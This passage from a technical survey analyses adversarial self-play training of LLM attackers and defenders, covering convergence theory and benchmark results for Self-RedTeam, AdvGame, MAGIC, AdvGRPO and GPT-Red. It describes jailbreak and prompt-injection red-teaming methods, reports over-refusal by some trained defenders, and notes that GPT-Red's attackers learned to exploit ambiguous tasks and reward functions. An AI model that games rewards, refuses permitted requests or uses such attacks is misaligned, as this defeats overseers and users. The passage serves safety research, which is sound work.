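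With these definitions, the gradients can never be aligned. Since J_A = −J_D at every θ, the two gradients always sum to zero and their inner product is −‖∇J_D‖². The paper's update formula is not zero because it uses role gradients, each of which differentiates only through one role's text.

The argument can be repaired with those role gradients. Let g_D be the gradient of the score through the defender's answers alone, and g_A the gradient of the attacker's reward through its prompts alone. Separate models would move along g_A and g_D individually, while a shared model moves along g_A + g_D. The first-order changes, per unit of step size, are:

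| Quantity | Separate weights | Shared weights |
|---|---|---|
| Defender's score against a frozen attacker | ‖g_D‖² | ‖g_D‖² + ⟨g_A, g_D⟩ |
| Attacker's reward against a frozen defender | ‖g_A‖² | ‖g_A‖² + ⟨g_A, g_D⟩ |
| Score in the training games | ‖g_D‖² − ‖g_A‖² | ‖g_D‖² − ‖g_A‖² |

A negative inner product slows both roles down, and a positive one helps both. In V = ab, the inner product cancels all progress with one shared weight, but with two shared weights it is zero and sharing does no harm. By the last row, interference has no first-order effect on the score during training, so ordinary training curves are a poor way to detect it. A developer could instead compute g_A and g_D on a large batch and measure the angle between them.

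La Malfa and colleagues also examine the signs of the updates. After a failed attack, training makes the defender's answer more likely and the attacker's prompt less likely. After a successful attack, it does the reverse. They describe this as a collision that leaves the model in a stagnant middle ground. But separate attacker and defender models would receive updates with these same signs, so the signs alone do not establish a conflict.

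### Separate adapters

Their alternative, Anchored Bipolicy Self-Play, freezes the base model and trains a separate small adapter for each role, so the attacker's updates cannot change the defender's adapter. An adapter is a set of low-rank matrices added to the model's weights. The largest pair tested on the 14B model had about 250 million parameters in total, or 1.8% of the model. The frozen base limits what the roles can learn, but it is not an anchor in the proximal sense, and the method still takes gradient steps.

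The table gives results in per cent for the starting model, Self-RedTeam and the adapter method, in that order. Lower is better in the first four rows.

| Benchmark | Qwen2.5-3B | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-14B |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuardTest attacks | 28.2 / 23.4 / 12.2 | 27.9 / 17.8 / 16.9 | 14.6 / 11.6 / 13.1 |
| WildJailbreak attacks | 94.9 / 88.5 / 72.1 | 89.7 / 72.6 / 75.6 | 84.5 / 66.1 / 70.6 |
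| DAN attacks | 67.7 / 60.3 / 32.0 | 61.3 / 42.3 / 38.3 | 64.7 / 46.7 / 44.6 |
| HarmBench attacks | 24.1 / 15.6 / 8.8 | 23.4 / 15.6 / 15.6 | 11.9 / 5.6 / 9.3 |
| Harmless XSTest prompts answered | 96.0 / 93.2 / 95.2 | 91.2 / 88.8 / 88.4 | 98.4 / 96.8 / 96.8 |

Adapters did clearly better than Self-RedTeam at 3B and about as well at 7B. At 14B, Self-RedTeam did better on three of the four sets of attacks, and the adapter model failed on slightly more plain harmful requests than the starting model (2.2% against 1.7%). This suggests that sharing weights doesn't cause a serious conflict at every size. A larger network may have more room to keep the roles apart, which would fit the two-weight example, but the experiments don't test this explanation.

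Separating the roles with adapters did not ensure a usable last iterate. One 7B run with larger adapters had a reasonable defender at step 50, but by step 100 its training had collapsed and the model answered only 3% of harmless XSTest prompts. La Malfa and colleagues used a run with smaller adapters for their main comparison.

The most direct evidence for their argument comes from matches between the two methods, with 100 harmful requests per match and GPT-5.4 as the judge. They ran these matches at 3B and 7B:

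| Attacker and defender | 3B success rate | 7B success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Self-RedTeam attacker, starting model defends | 18% | 9% |
| Adapter attacker, starting model defends | 35% | 24% |
| Self-RedTeam attacker, adapter model defends | 6% | 6% |
| Adapter attacker, Self-RedTeam defends | 17% | 18% |

The adapter attackers were stronger against the same starting model, so the difference cannot come from the defender. But some of the gap at 3B arose because the Self-RedTeam attacker often failed to write a usable prompt. The methods also differ in their learning rates, KL settings and number of trainable parameters, so the matches do not isolate the effect of sharing weights. Training a single adapter for both roles, with everything else unchanged, would test that effect more cleanly.

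Whatever its cause, the result in the last row matters for convergence because it shows that Self-RedTeam's own attacker was well short of a best response. The defender looked almost perfectly harmless against that attacker in training, but an attacker of the same size from a different run succeeded about one time in six.

### Safety Self-Play

In *Be Your Own Red Teamer*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) also train one model in both roles. Their system, Safety Self-Play, uses a judge to score each answer from 1 (a refusal or safe redirection) to 5 (full compliance with a harmful request). The attacker earns (score − 1)/4 and the defender earns (5 − score)/4. These rewards always sum to 1, so the game is zero-sum apart from a constant.

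The stated training objective is the expected value of the defender's reward plus λ times the attacker's reward, with the same parameters θ producing both roles' text. Because the rewards sum to 1, this equals λ plus (1 − λ) times the defender's expected reward. The objective is constant at λ = 1, and at any other value maximizing it favours only one role. Adversarial learning is possible only if each role's gradient passes through the text that role generates, as in Self-RedTeam.

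All 5,000 training goals are harmful, and refusing always earns the full defence reward. Always refusing is therefore a best response to every attacker, so the useless equilibrium that La Malfa and colleagues describe exists under the actual training rewards. The trained models refused about 25% of safe prompts on a test of over-refusal, the lowest rate among five defences, but the comparison omits the undefended models.

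A tabular defender in this game would learn to refuse and then stop changing. In practice, the two reward curves oscillated around 0.5, far from the equilibrium defence reward of 1. Wang and colleagues attribute this to a cycle in which the model adapts to its current opponent and forgets earlier ones. Because the rewards sum to 1, the curves always mirror each other, so the mirroring is not evidence of a cycle. Sampling noise may also explain part of the oscillation, since the average reward over their batches of eight exchanges can have a standard deviation of up to 0.18.

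Their remedy is a pool of past failures. It stores goals for which the attacker earned a reward below 0.5 and attack prompts for which the defender's reward was below 0.5. Training revisits these cases, prioritizing those with low rewards and those it has seldom replayed. The defender faces old attacks alongside new ones, which should make fixed weaknesses less likely to return. However, a case leaves the pool once its reward reaches 0.5, and the system can then detect that the weakness has returned only if the attacker finds it again.

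With the pool, both reward curves rose. The two players cannot both gain on the same exchange, so the curves must average over different exchanges, such as the stored failures that each role revisits. Benchmark results are better evidence that the pool helped. Removing it raised PAIR's success rate against Qwen2.5-7B from 2.4% to 5.5%.

Splitting the attacker and defender into two models raised that rate further, to 6.9%, and made the defender worse against all six attacks on all four models tested. The collision argument predicts the opposite. Sharing can help if practice at writing attacks also teaches the model to recognise them, which would make the inner product of the role gradients positive. The two studies use different rewards and separate the roles differently, one with full models and the other with adapters on a common base, so their results do not settle whether sharing helps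 or hurts in general.

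## AdvGame: separate models with different rewards

Self-RedTeam gives its two roles almost exactly opposite rewards. Paulus, Kulikov and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games*, argue that this is a mistake. Their system, AdvGame, trains the attacker and defender as separate models with rewards that only partly conflict. This gives the game a different mathematical structure, and reaching an equilibrium no longer relies on monotonicity.

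### How AdvGame works

Each round starts with a seed, a plain request labeled harmful or benign in the dataset. The attacker receives the seed with its label and rewrites it into two prompts. The defender receives only the prompts and writes two answers to each. A language model then reads the answers in pairs and scores both, and the higher score wins. Paulus and colleagues chose pairwise judging because language models compare answers more reliably than they grade them one at a time.

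On a harmful seed, the defender's better answer is the one that deflects, giving safe, related information in place of what the user asked for. On a benign seed, it is the more helpful one. The attacker has the opposite preferences, so its better prompt is the one whose answer complies more on a harmful seed or deflects more on a benign seed. A prompt that keeps the seed's meaning always beats one that doesn't.

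Both models learn by direct preference optimisation (DPO), which raises the odds of the winning text over the losing one. For the defender, with winning answer y₁ and losing answer y₂, the loss is

−log σ(β[log(π(y₁|x)/π_ref(y₁|x)) − log(π(y₂|x)/π_ref(y₂|x))]),

where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)) and π_ref is the starting model. The attacker's loss has the same form. Behind this loss stands the usual objective, in which each player maximises its own expected reward minus β times its own KL divergence from its starting model. AdvGame uses β = 0.1.

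The obvious alternative is a zero-sum game, which would reward the attacker whenever the defender does badly. Paulus and colleagues object that this makes the attacker's task too easy, because the attacker can win by confusing the defender into writing gibberish, which neither deflects nor helps. The objection is plausible but untested, since their published ablations do not include a zero-sum version.

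### Rewards that do not cancel

A harmful request with three possible answers shows what the change does to the game. Suppose each player's reward is 1 for the answer it wants and 0 otherwise:

| Answer | Defender's reward | Attacker's reward | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complies | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Deflects | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Gibberish | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If the two players' rewards had the same sum in every row, the game would be zero-sum apart from a constant. Gibberish breaks the pattern because it lowers one player's reward without raising the other's.

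Monotonicity fails as a result, even for tabular policies. Let g(x) be the probability that the defender answers prompt x with gibberish. For two pairs of strategies (ρ, π) and (ρ', π'), the inner product in the definition of monotonicity works out to

the sum, over all prompts x, of [ρ(x) − ρ'(x)] · [g(x) − g'(x)].

This follows because the attacker's reward contributes the change in the probability of complying, the defender's the change in the probability of deflecting, and the three probabilities add up to one. Suppose that in one situation the attacker always sends prompt A and the defender never writes gibberish, while in another the attacker always sends prompt B and the defender would answer A, but not B, with gibberish. The inner product is then −1. The four-inequality proof for zero-sum games fails here because the players have a common interest in avoiding gibberish.

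### An equilibrium without monotonicity

Paulus and colleagues prove that their game has a unique equilibrium by a route that does not need monotonicity. As in the single-turn game, a tabular defender can treat each prompt separately, and its best choice for prompt x is

π⋆(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x) · exp(R_D(x, y)/β),

where R_D is the defender's reward. The attacker appears nowhere in this formula. Once the defender has settled on π⋆, the attacker faces an ordinary problem with one learner and a fixed target, and its KL penalty gives that problem a unique solution too.

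This result is strong for a tabular defender. With the rewards in the table, the odds of complying over deflecting fall to about 1/22,000 (e^(−10)) of their value under the starting model. This holds for each prompt, whereas Theorem 1 of Liu and colleagues only guarantees an expected score. But the argument depends on three features of the tabular problem that a trained language model lacks.

The defender's gradient is a sum over prompts, with each prompt's term multiplied by ρ(x). In a tabular policy, each term has its own variables, so every term must be zero at the optimum and the factors ρ(x) make no difference. In a network, the prompts share weights, so only the sum has to be zero. When the attacker changes the mix of prompts, that sum changes, and so do the defender's best weights.

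Hidden information has the same effect. The correct answer depends on the seed, which the defender never sees, and the appendix to the AdvGame paper notes that the model has to infer it from the prompt. Suppose the attacker can turn both a harmful and a benign seed into the same text, and the seed is harmful in a share q of the cases where it uses that text. With the rewards above, the defender's optimal odds of deflecting rather than complying are the starting model's odds times exp((2q − 1)/β). If the starting model does each half the time and q rises from 45% to 55%, the optimal deflection rate rises from 27% to 73%. This is the comply-or-refuse game with a penalty that makes the defender's response less abrupt. The faithfulness check makes such overlaps rarer, but it can't rule out a request that serves both purposes.

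The formula also describes answers to prompts that the attacker never sends. If ρ(x) is zero, the defender's objective does not depend on its answers to x, so every policy for x is optimal. The attacker's KL penalty formally prevents this by keeping every prompt's probability above zero. But an AdvGame run of 1,000 steps, with 32 seeds per step and two prompts per seed, produces at most 64,000 prompts, and prompts outside that set contribute nothing to training.

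How much an attacker's range of attacks narrows during training therefore matters, and Tava (2026) measured it in *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*. Tava trained a Qwen2.5-14B attacker against a Phi-4-mini defender in three runs, with two attacker updates per defender update and a reward for success alone. After every attacker update, the attacker wrote eight attacks for each of 26 harmful requests. Tava converted the attacks into vectors representing their meaning, averaged the distances between attacks on the same request, and divided by the untrained attacker's average.

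After 24 attacker updates, the spread had fallen to 0.63, 0.61 and 0.63 of its starting value in the three runs. In two runs the attacker first became more varied, with the spread reaching 1.41 and 1.66 times its starting value, and in one run the spread recovered from 0.66 to 0.83 before falling again. Tava also decided when to stop after seeing the intermediate results, so the confidence intervals are less reliable than they look. Still, the three runs used different random seeds and ended at nearly the same fraction of their starting spread.

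The attackers had not settled either. Their success rate against the current defender was still rising when training ended, from about 4% in the early updates to about 40% in the last ones. The experiment had no run with a frozen defender, so we can't tell whether the defender's updates contributed to the narrowing.

### The penalty each player pays for itself

As the preference games showed, returning to exactly opposed rewards can fail to restore monotonicity when each player's objective includes only its own KL penalty, as in AdvGame. The calculation below, derived here rather than taken from the AdvGame paper, shows how far the defender can drift before monotonicity fails.

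Let the attacker minimise the expected score V and the defender maximise it, with the same penalty weight β for both. Their losses are

attacker: V(ρ, π) + β KL(ρ‖ρ_ref)

defender: −V(ρ, π) + β · (the sum, over x, of ρ(x) · KL(π(·|x)‖π_ref(·|x))).

The defender's penalty carries the factor ρ(x) because training measures it on the prompts the attacker sends. Write ℓ(y|x) = log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)). Differentiating each loss with respect to its owner's probabilities gives the entries of the game operator:

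attacker, at x: (the sum, over y, of π(y|x) r(x, y)) + β log(ρ(x)/ρ_ref(x)) + β

defender, at (x, y): ρ(x) · [−r(x, y) + β ℓ(y|x) + β].

Now change the attacker's probabilities by small amounts u(x) and the defender's by small amounts v(y|x). The amounts u(x) sum to zero over prompts, and for each prompt the amounts v(y|x) sum to zero over answers. To leading order, the inner product of the change in the operator with the change in strategies has two parts:

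attacker: Σₓ u(x) · [Σ_y v(y|x) r(x, y) + β u(x)/ρ(x)]

defender: Σₓ Σ_y v(y|x) · [u(x)(−r(x, y) + β ℓ(y|x) + β) + β ρ(x) v(y|x)/π(y|x)].

When the parts are added, the scores cancel, as they should in a game with opposed rewards. The constant β drops out because v sums to zero. What remains is

β · Σₓ [u(x)²/ρ(x) + u(x) Σ_y v(y|x) ℓ(y|x) + ρ(x) Σ_y v(y|x)²/π(y|x)].

Only the middle term can be negative. This cross term, β·log(π/π_ref), remains because the attacker's choice of prompts affects the defender's penalty, which the attacker's loss does not include.

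To see when the middle term wins, let s²(x) be the variance of ℓ(y|x) when y is drawn from π(·|x). By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, the size of Σ_y v ℓ is at most s(x) times the square root of Σ_y v²/π, and some choice of v reaches this bound. Choosing the worst v for every prompt reduces the whole expression to

β · Σₓ (u(x)²/ρ(x)) · (1 − s²(x)/4).

If the variance is at most 4 on every prompt, the expression is never negative, so the game is monotone on any convex region where this bound holds. If the variance exceeds 4 on two prompts, moving attack probability from one to the other makes the expression negative, so the game is not monotone.

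A variance of 4 is not extreme. Suppose the starting model refuses a certain prompt 1% of the time and otherwise gives one fixed answer. The variance is zero at the start of training, 5.3 when the defender refuses half the time and 0.8 when it refuses 99% of the time. Monotonicity can therefore disappear in the middle of a run and return later. Long answers can also increase the variance, because the log-ratio adds up over tokens. If each of 200 tokens contributes an independent variance of 0.02, the total is 4.

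A larger β leaves the threshold unchanged because β multiplies every term, but it helps indirectly by holding the defender closer to its starting model. At the defender's best response, ℓ equals r/β plus a constant, so with scores between −1 and 1 the variance of ℓ is at most 1/β². This bound is 4 for β = 0.5 and 100 for β = 0.1.

DeepNash's fix adds each player's penalty to the other player's reward, which cancels the cross term. The two remaining terms are non-negative, so the game is monotone for every policy.

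This would not be enough in AdvGame itself, because the players' rewards do not cancel. If S(x, y) is the sum of the two rewards, the same steps lead to the same condition with ℓ − S/β in place of ℓ. At the starting model ℓ is zero, and in the three-answer example the variance is g(1 − g)/β². With β = 0.1, it exceeds 4 once the probability of gibberish is above about 4%. A good chat model rarely writes that much gibberish, but ordinary refusals can also push the variance above 4. The deflection judge is instructed to give a flat refusal about 4 points out of 10 and a good deflection about 9. If neither response earns the attacker anything and the judge's scores are rescaled to run from 0 to 1, a defender that refuses half the time and deflects the other half has a variance of about 6.

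### Results

The table compares the starting models, Self-RedTeam and the main version of AdvGame, in that order. All figures are percentages from the AdvGame paper. Every row except PAIR and GCG uses a fixed set of prompts, and GPT-4o judged the answers. PAIR and GCG instead search for a prompt that works against the model being tested.

| Test | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| HarmBench attacks that succeeded | 31.6 / 16.8 / 4.7 | 25.0 / 14.9 / 7.4 |
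| WildJailbreak attacks | 69.6 / 41.1 / 8.5 | 58.6 / 11.5 / 6.4 |
| DAN attacks | 36.3 / 36.3 / 10.3 | 49.3 / 32.3 / 42.0 |
| PAIR attacks | 45.0 / 37.2 / 7.2 | 42.5 / 23.7 / 9.1 |
| GCG attacks | 61.6 / 23.4 / 25.3 | 42.8 / 25.3 / 24.4 |
| Harmless WildJailbreak prompts answered | 100.0 / 98.4 / 94.4 | 98.8 / 72.8 / 69.9 |

On Qwen, the gains are large, with little loss of helpfulness. On Llama, the defender remained weak against DAN and refused almost a third of the harmless prompts written to look like attacks. These refusals illustrate the problem of unsent prompts. Paulus and colleagues attribute them to a weaker attacker, which seldom produced harmless prompts of that kind for the defender to train on.

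With ten attempts per request, AdvGame's attacker succeeded against its Qwen defender on 11.3% of HarmBench requests. GCG succeeded on 25.3%, so stronger attacks existed. But GCG's prompts are strings that no person would write, and the attacker's KL penalty rules them out in practice. The trained attacker compares well with readable attacks such as PAIR.

### What the moving average did

In the main version of AdvGame, the weights in training do not write the prompts and answers. Moving averages of both models' weights write them, the current weights learn from them, and the run returns the averages as its final models. The ablations on Qwen2.5-7B show how much this matters:

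| Version | HarmBench | WildJailbreak | DAN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 4.7 | 8.5 | 10.3 |
| Attacker learns only the output format | 5.1 | 16.6 | 15.0 |
| Judge scores one answer at a time | 14.1 | 30.8 | 20.7 |
| No moving average | 19.9 | 49.5 | 25.0 |

Removing the average did more damage than any other change. There are reasons to think the average acts as a proximal anchor. It trails behind the current weights, so each player trains against an opponent that changes slowly. If training settles, the lag disappears, as it does with a moving anchor. The design is also based on Nash-MD, a method for preference games in which each step penalises distance from a mixture of the current policy and the starting model. Nash-MD has a last-iterate convergence proof for tabular policies, and AdvGame's average approximates that mixture with little computation.

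AdvGame's loss function differs from Nash Prox's. Nash Prox penalises divergence from its moving average, whereas AdvGame always penalises divergence from the starting model and uses the average only to generate training data. For a tabular defender with accurate preferences, the same policy minimises the DPO loss whichever model generated the answers, provided every answer can occur. The average may change the path training takes, but the loss doesn't pull the weights towards the average.

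The size of the lag is also unclear. The paper calls 0.95 the decay rate, which normally means that the average keeps 95% of its old value at each step and lags the current weights by a mean of 19 steps. The printed formula instead gives the 95% to the newest weights, which would leave almost no lag.

The ablation also does not isolate the average's effect on the game. Removing the average changes both the training data and the returned model. Averaged networks beat the latest checkpoint in Generals.io and often in Stratego, so part of the gain could come from returning an average. Another part may not depend on a changing opponent, since the method still cut HarmBench failures from 31.6% to 5.1% with an attacker that never learned to attack. Running that version without the average would show whether the average stabilizes the game or only DPO, but the paper does not report this combination.

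Another result is evidence against a general stabilising effect. Paulus and colleagues also trained a version with group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which scores a batch of answers to one prompt and reinforces those above the batch's mean. In that version, using the moving average to generate the data raised attack success from 14.9% to 33.6% on HarmBench and from 22.3% to 55.6% on WildJailbreak. The reversal is probably because GRPO is designed for data from the current policy, while DPO can tolerate older data. But if slowing the opponent were what mattered most, both versions should have improved.

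None of the experiments tested convergence. That would have required training new attackers against saved defenders, or playing old attackers against new defenders. The paper reports reward curves, which were smoother for DPO than for GRPO, and a single result per ablation, but it doesn't report variation across seeds.

### MAGIC and the order of play

MAGIC, by Wen and colleagues, also trains separate models but keeps the rewards close to zero-sum. The attacker receives the negative of the defender's reward, plus a bonus for following the output format. Since the bonus depends only on the attacker's text, it adds a constant to the game operator and leaves the inner product unchanged. The KL penalty has weight zero. MAGIC's game is therefore monotone in policy space if the judge's labels depend only on the text the defender reads. In this respect, it is closer than AdvGame to meeting the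 conditions of the convergence theorem.

MAGIC aims at the subgame perfect equilibrium described for Self-RedTeam, which requires the defender to give a best response to every prompt. Computing it would mean solving the defender's problem completely before each attacker update, so MAGIC approximates it with a partly trained defender. It trains the defender for 15 GRPO steps against a frozen attacker, then the attacker for 15 steps against a frozen defender, and repeats.

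Longer turns alone do not remove cycles. In the game V = ab, each player's gradient depends only on the other player's strategy, which is frozen during the turn, so N gradient steps of size η add up to one step of size Nη. This is the alternating gradient method with a longer step, and the players keep circling on an ellipse as long as Nη is below 2.

Wen and colleagues ran a test that could reveal a cycle, playing attackers and defenders from different stages of training against each other on 320 HarmBench requests. The attacker improved early on, the defender caught up, and the results then changed little, which they describe as reaching an equilibrium. Their transfer experiment casts doubt on this. Against the original Qwen2.5-7B, the trained attacker succeeded on 58.0% of 600 requests and an untrained one on 37.3%. Against the trained defender, the trained attacker succeeded on 9.0% and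 the untrained one on 10.5%. An attacker that does no better than an untrained model is not close to a best response. PAIR, with three rounds of refinement, succeeded against the same defender on 25.3% of HarmBench requests, and a stronger search method succeeded on 54.7%. The requests differ between these tests, but the gap is wide enough to suggest that the attacker had stopped finding the defender's remaining weaknesses.

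The ablations also complicate the case for training the attacker:

| Version, Qwen2.5-7B | WildJailbreak attacks that succeeded | Harmless WildJailbreak prompts answered | Harmless XSTest prompts answered | AlpacaEval 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 70.1 | 99.2 | 94.0 | 33.7 |
| No attacker, plain harmful requests only | 12.7 | 49.6 | 99.6 | 34.5 |
| Frozen attacker | 12.7 | 91.6 | 81.2 | 23.5 |
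| Full MAGIC | 19.8 | 96.8 | 94.5 | 33.2 |

In one system, a defender trained against a frozen attacker resisted more attacks than one trained against a learning attacker, but was less helpful. In AdvGame, the defender trained against a learning attacker had half as many failures on WildJailbreak as the one trained against a frozen attacker. The two systems stop at different points on the trade-off between safety and refusal, so neither result is much evidence of how close the players came to an equilibrium.

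### AdvGRPO and the length of a turn

Bullwinkel and colleagues train both players with GRPO in a system called AdvGRPO. On harmful requests, the attacker gets a score A between 0 and 1 and the defender gets 1 − A. The attacker also gets a reward for well-made prompts, and the defender gets one for helpful answers to benign requests taken straight from a dataset. Each extra reward depends on only one player, so before penalties and rescaling the game is zero-sum in effect and monotone in policy space. Training departs from this game because each player's objective includes only its own KL penalty, and because the trainer rescales every reward by its spread within a group, which changes the gradients.

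The two models take turns of ten steps. To test whether turn length matters, the team shortened the turns to one step. They also tried starting from an attacker with no previous training. The table gives the mean and standard deviation of attack success, in per cent, over three seeds.

| Version | HarmBench | WildJailbreak | DAN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 4.9 ± 1.2 | 21.8 ± 5.4 | 22.9 ± 5.8 |
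| Turns of one step | 6.0 ± 1.8 | 22.9 ± 6.6 | 28.2 ± 5.9 |
| Untrained attacker at the start | 7.1 ± 1.5 | 32.1 ± 16.9 | 29.4 ± 6.0 |

Longer turns did slightly better on average, but every difference is within about one standard deviation. The starting attacker seems to matter more. When both models start from scratch, the defender dominates, because deflecting a weak attack is easier than inventing a strong one. Runs that differed only in their random seed also produced very different defenders, with a spread of 16.9 points on WildJailbreak.

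In a longer run, both players' rewards fluctuated and then levelled off after about 500 steps, which Bullwinkel and colleagues describe as convergence. The ablations compare models trained for only 300 steps, before that point. The levelling off is weak evidence of convergence because the attacker had collapsed onto a few ways of framing its requests. Two methods for keeping its word choices varied did not restore variety in its strategies. The team suspects that the defender is weak against DAN because the attacker used so few strategies.

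AdvGRPO's defender answered 95.6% of harmless XSTest prompts, compared with 81.2% for AdvGame's, and Bullwinkel and colleagues count this as an advantage. But they took the AdvGame figure from the AdvGame paper, which used a different judge. The untrained model scored 82.4% with that paper's judge and 95.6% with theirs. Relative to this starting model, AdvGRPO's score did not change and AdvGame's fell by about one point. The attack results also come from different judges, so the ranking of the two defenders is uncertain.

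### The nearest things to a proximal step

No published system for training an attacker against a defender appears to take a full proximal, extragradient or optimistic gradient step, though a few come close.

When comparing two attack prompts, AdvGame's judge considers only the better of the defender's two answers to each, a feature the paper calls optimistic. If each answer is harmful with probability p, both are harmful with probability p², so the attacker trains against a somewhat improved defender. The feature made the final defender slightly better. Extragradient also evaluates each player against an opponent that has moved ahead, but it does so for both players and along their actual gradients, whereas AdvGame does it only for the attacker.

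The closest match is older. Zheng, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Toward Optimal LLM Alignments Using Two-Player Games*, penalise each player for its KL divergence from its own previous policy, so both anchors move at every round. With exact optimisation, round t gives

π_t(y|x) ∝ π_{t−1}(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β)

ρ_t(x) ∝ ρ_{t−1}(x) · exp([D(x) − r̄_{t−1}(x)]/τ),

where D(x) is a bonus for unusual prompts, τ is the attacker's penalty weight and r̄_{t−1}(x) is the expected score of the previous defender on x. A proximal step would use the new defender's score, r̄_t(x). As in MPO's implementation, that one difference makes the method multiplicative weights.

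Its convergence theorem therefore covers the average policies, whose exploitability falls like 1/√T after T rounds if the penalty weights grow like √T, but the algorithm that Zheng and colleagues run returns the last policies. This difference is harmless for a tabular defender, because the formula for π_t does not involve the attacker and the defender moves steadily towards the highest-scoring answer to every prompt. The lack of a proof for the last policies matters when the defender is a network, because changing one answer disturbs others. The same paper shows that the bonus for unusual prompts is needed because the attacker converges to a single prompt without it.

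*Enhancing LLM Safety Through a Theoretical Minimax Game Lens* (2025) proves convergence at a geometric rate for a generator of harmful text playing against a classifier that tries to detect it. The proof shows that, for a suitable regularisation weight β, each round of updates is a contraction, meaning that it brings any two pairs of strategies closer together. In the comply-or-refuse game, if each player's payoff is reduced by β times its KL divergence from an even mix, the best responses are b = tanh(a/β) and a = −tanh(b/β). Repeating them converges from every starting point when β is above 1, but for smaller β the players overshoot and keep circling. A proximal method would converge at any β, because its moving anchor limits how far the strategies can move in each round.

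Another way to address circling is to keep every policy. *Evolving Diverse Red-team Language Models in Multi-round Multi-agent Games* (2023) maintains populations of attackers and defenders and repeatedly solves the smaller game of choosing among them, which is guaranteed to approach an approximate equilibrium. The equilibrium strategy is a mixture of stored models, so a developer who wants the guarantee has to deploy the mixture. A developer can also use the population only to provide training opponents, and deploy a single defender.

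## GPT-Red: an attacker trained against many defenders

GPT-Red, which OpenAI described in July 2026, is one attacker trained against a population of defenders. OpenAI then uses it to help train the single model it ships. Wallace and colleagues used roughly as much compute to train GPT-Red as OpenAI uses for the reinforcement learning of a recent GPT-5 production model, and they call this the largest safety training run on record.

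### The game

Most of GPT-Red's attacks are prompt injections, texts that make a model follow instructions from someone with no authority to give them. In a direct injection, a user tries to override the developer's instructions. In an indirect injection, the text is in material that an AI agent reads, such as a web page, an email or a file. The game also includes jailbreaks, which are attempts to get harmful assistance from a model, but GPT-Red has trained less on those.

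Each round has five steps:

1. The trainer picks a task, a defender, a place where the attacker may insert text, and a goal, such as making the defender leak simulated private data.
2. The attacker tries out attacks on that defender, studies the results and submits one final attack.
3. Programs and language models check that the attack obeys the rules. An invalid attack earns a reward of 0.
4. The defender meets the final attack in the middle of its task and carries on from there.
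5. The trainer scores both players and updates both by reinforcement learning, ignoring the trial attacks.

Like the rules in Stratego, the validity checks define which moves are allowed. Without them, an attacker could win by editing parts of the task that no real attacker controls. Trained attackers still learned to exploit ambiguities in the tasks and reward functions. In its system card for GPT-5.6, OpenAI describes an updated set of tasks with grading that is less ambiguous and harder to game.

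The rewards differ by type of attack. For jailbreaks, the attacker tries to raise a harmfulness score and the defender tries to lower it, so the game is zero-sum apart from the validity checks. Direct injections often have symmetric rewards too. For indirect injections, the attacker needs its attack to succeed, while the defender must both resist the attack and finish its original task. If the defender resists but abandons the task, neither player earns a reward. If each player's reward is 1 for the outcome it wants and 0 otherwise, the payoffs match AdvGame's three-answer example, with an abandoned task in place of gibberish. The game is then not monotone, even for tabular policies.

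Wallace and colleagues do not specify the learning algorithm or mention any anchor. They describe the defenders as learning at the same time as the attacker, but say that the full-scale run used a suite of past models up to GPT-5.5. They do not report how many of these models kept learning.

### An attacker that can query the defender

In the systems covered so far, the attacker usually writes its training prompts without trying them out. GPT-Red instead searches for a weakness in the defender it currently faces. In a test with an untrained attacker, Wallace and colleagues found that refining an attack over successive queries succeeded more often than making the same number of independent attempts, especially when that number was large.

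The comply-or-refuse game shows how such a search could affect convergence. Suppose the attacker always finds its best response to the current defender, sending only harmful requests when b is positive and only harmless ones when b is negative. Each of the defender's gradient steps then moves b towards zero by η until b is within η of zero, and b remains in that range. With η = 0.05, no attacker can then succeed more than 52.5% of the time. Ordinary simultaneous gradient steps, by contrast, spiral outward.

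If the attacker's search always finds the best attack, the defender is in effect a single learner minimising its worst-case loss. That loss is convex in the defender's policy because it is the maximum of linear functions. The result doesn't carry over directly to GPT-Red, which has limited queries and faces defenders whose loss is not convex in their weights. But it suggests that a stronger search could reduce cycling without a proximal term.

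### What happened during training

The published training curves come from smaller controlled runs, not from the run that produced GPT-Red. The attacker started from an internal OpenAI model trained to be helpful without refusing, and the defender from a smaller GPT-5-series model. The attacker's task was to make the defender break a higher-priority instruction.

Attack success against the defender rose and fell repeatedly. Wallace and colleagues link each fall to the defender learning to resist one kind of attack, after which the attacker found another. Meanwhile, the defender's robustness on held-out tests climbed roughly steadily. It climbed faster and ended higher than that of defenders trained against frozen attackers, including attackers that could query the defender.

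The choice of opponents affected how varied the attacks were. With a single learning defender, the attacker often collapsed onto a narrow class of strategies. Attackers trained against a defender that did not learn were also prone to collapse, and did worse against defenders not seen in training. In another experiment, an early version of GPT-Red trained against nine frozen defenders, and its successful attacks on one often failed on the others. When each defender has a different weakness, an attacker that relies on one strategy gets less reward than one that looks for each defender's weakness.

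GPT-Red can find out whether it faces a defender that mostly complies or one that mostly refuses, and choose a different attack for each. An attacker that could not tell them apart would have to choose a single mix of requests for both, as if it were training against an average opponent. By adapting to each defender, GPT-Red learns a general skill at finding best responses, which is useful for testing new models but does not by itself bring the players to equilibrium.

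### Cross-play tables

A training curve only shows how each attacker does against the defender from the same step, so attack success can rise and fall whether the players are cycling or making progress. A cross-play table shows how every saved attacker does against every saved defender. Two invented games show how this table can distinguish cycling from progress.

In the first, the players in the comply-or-refuse game circle the equilibrium at a distance of 1, and the trainer saves both players every quarter of a cycle. At each save, a and b are each either 0.71 or −0.71, and an attack succeeds with probability (1 − ab)/2. The table gives attack success in per cent, with pairs saved at the same step in bold.

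| Cycling game | Defender 1 | Defender 2 | Defender 3 | Defender 4 | Defender 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker 1 | **25** | 25 | 75 | 75 | 25 |
| Attacker 2 | 75 | **75** | 25 | 25 | 75 |
| Attacker 3 | 75 | 75 | **25** | 25 | 75 |
| Attacker 4 | 25 | 25 | 75 | **75** | 25 |
| Attacker 5 | 25 | 25 | 75 | 75 | **25** |

In the second game, the odds that an attack succeeds are 3^(a − d), where a is the attacker's skill and d is the defender's. The attackers' skills are 0, 2, 2, 4 and 4, and the defenders' are 1, 1, 3, 3 and 5.

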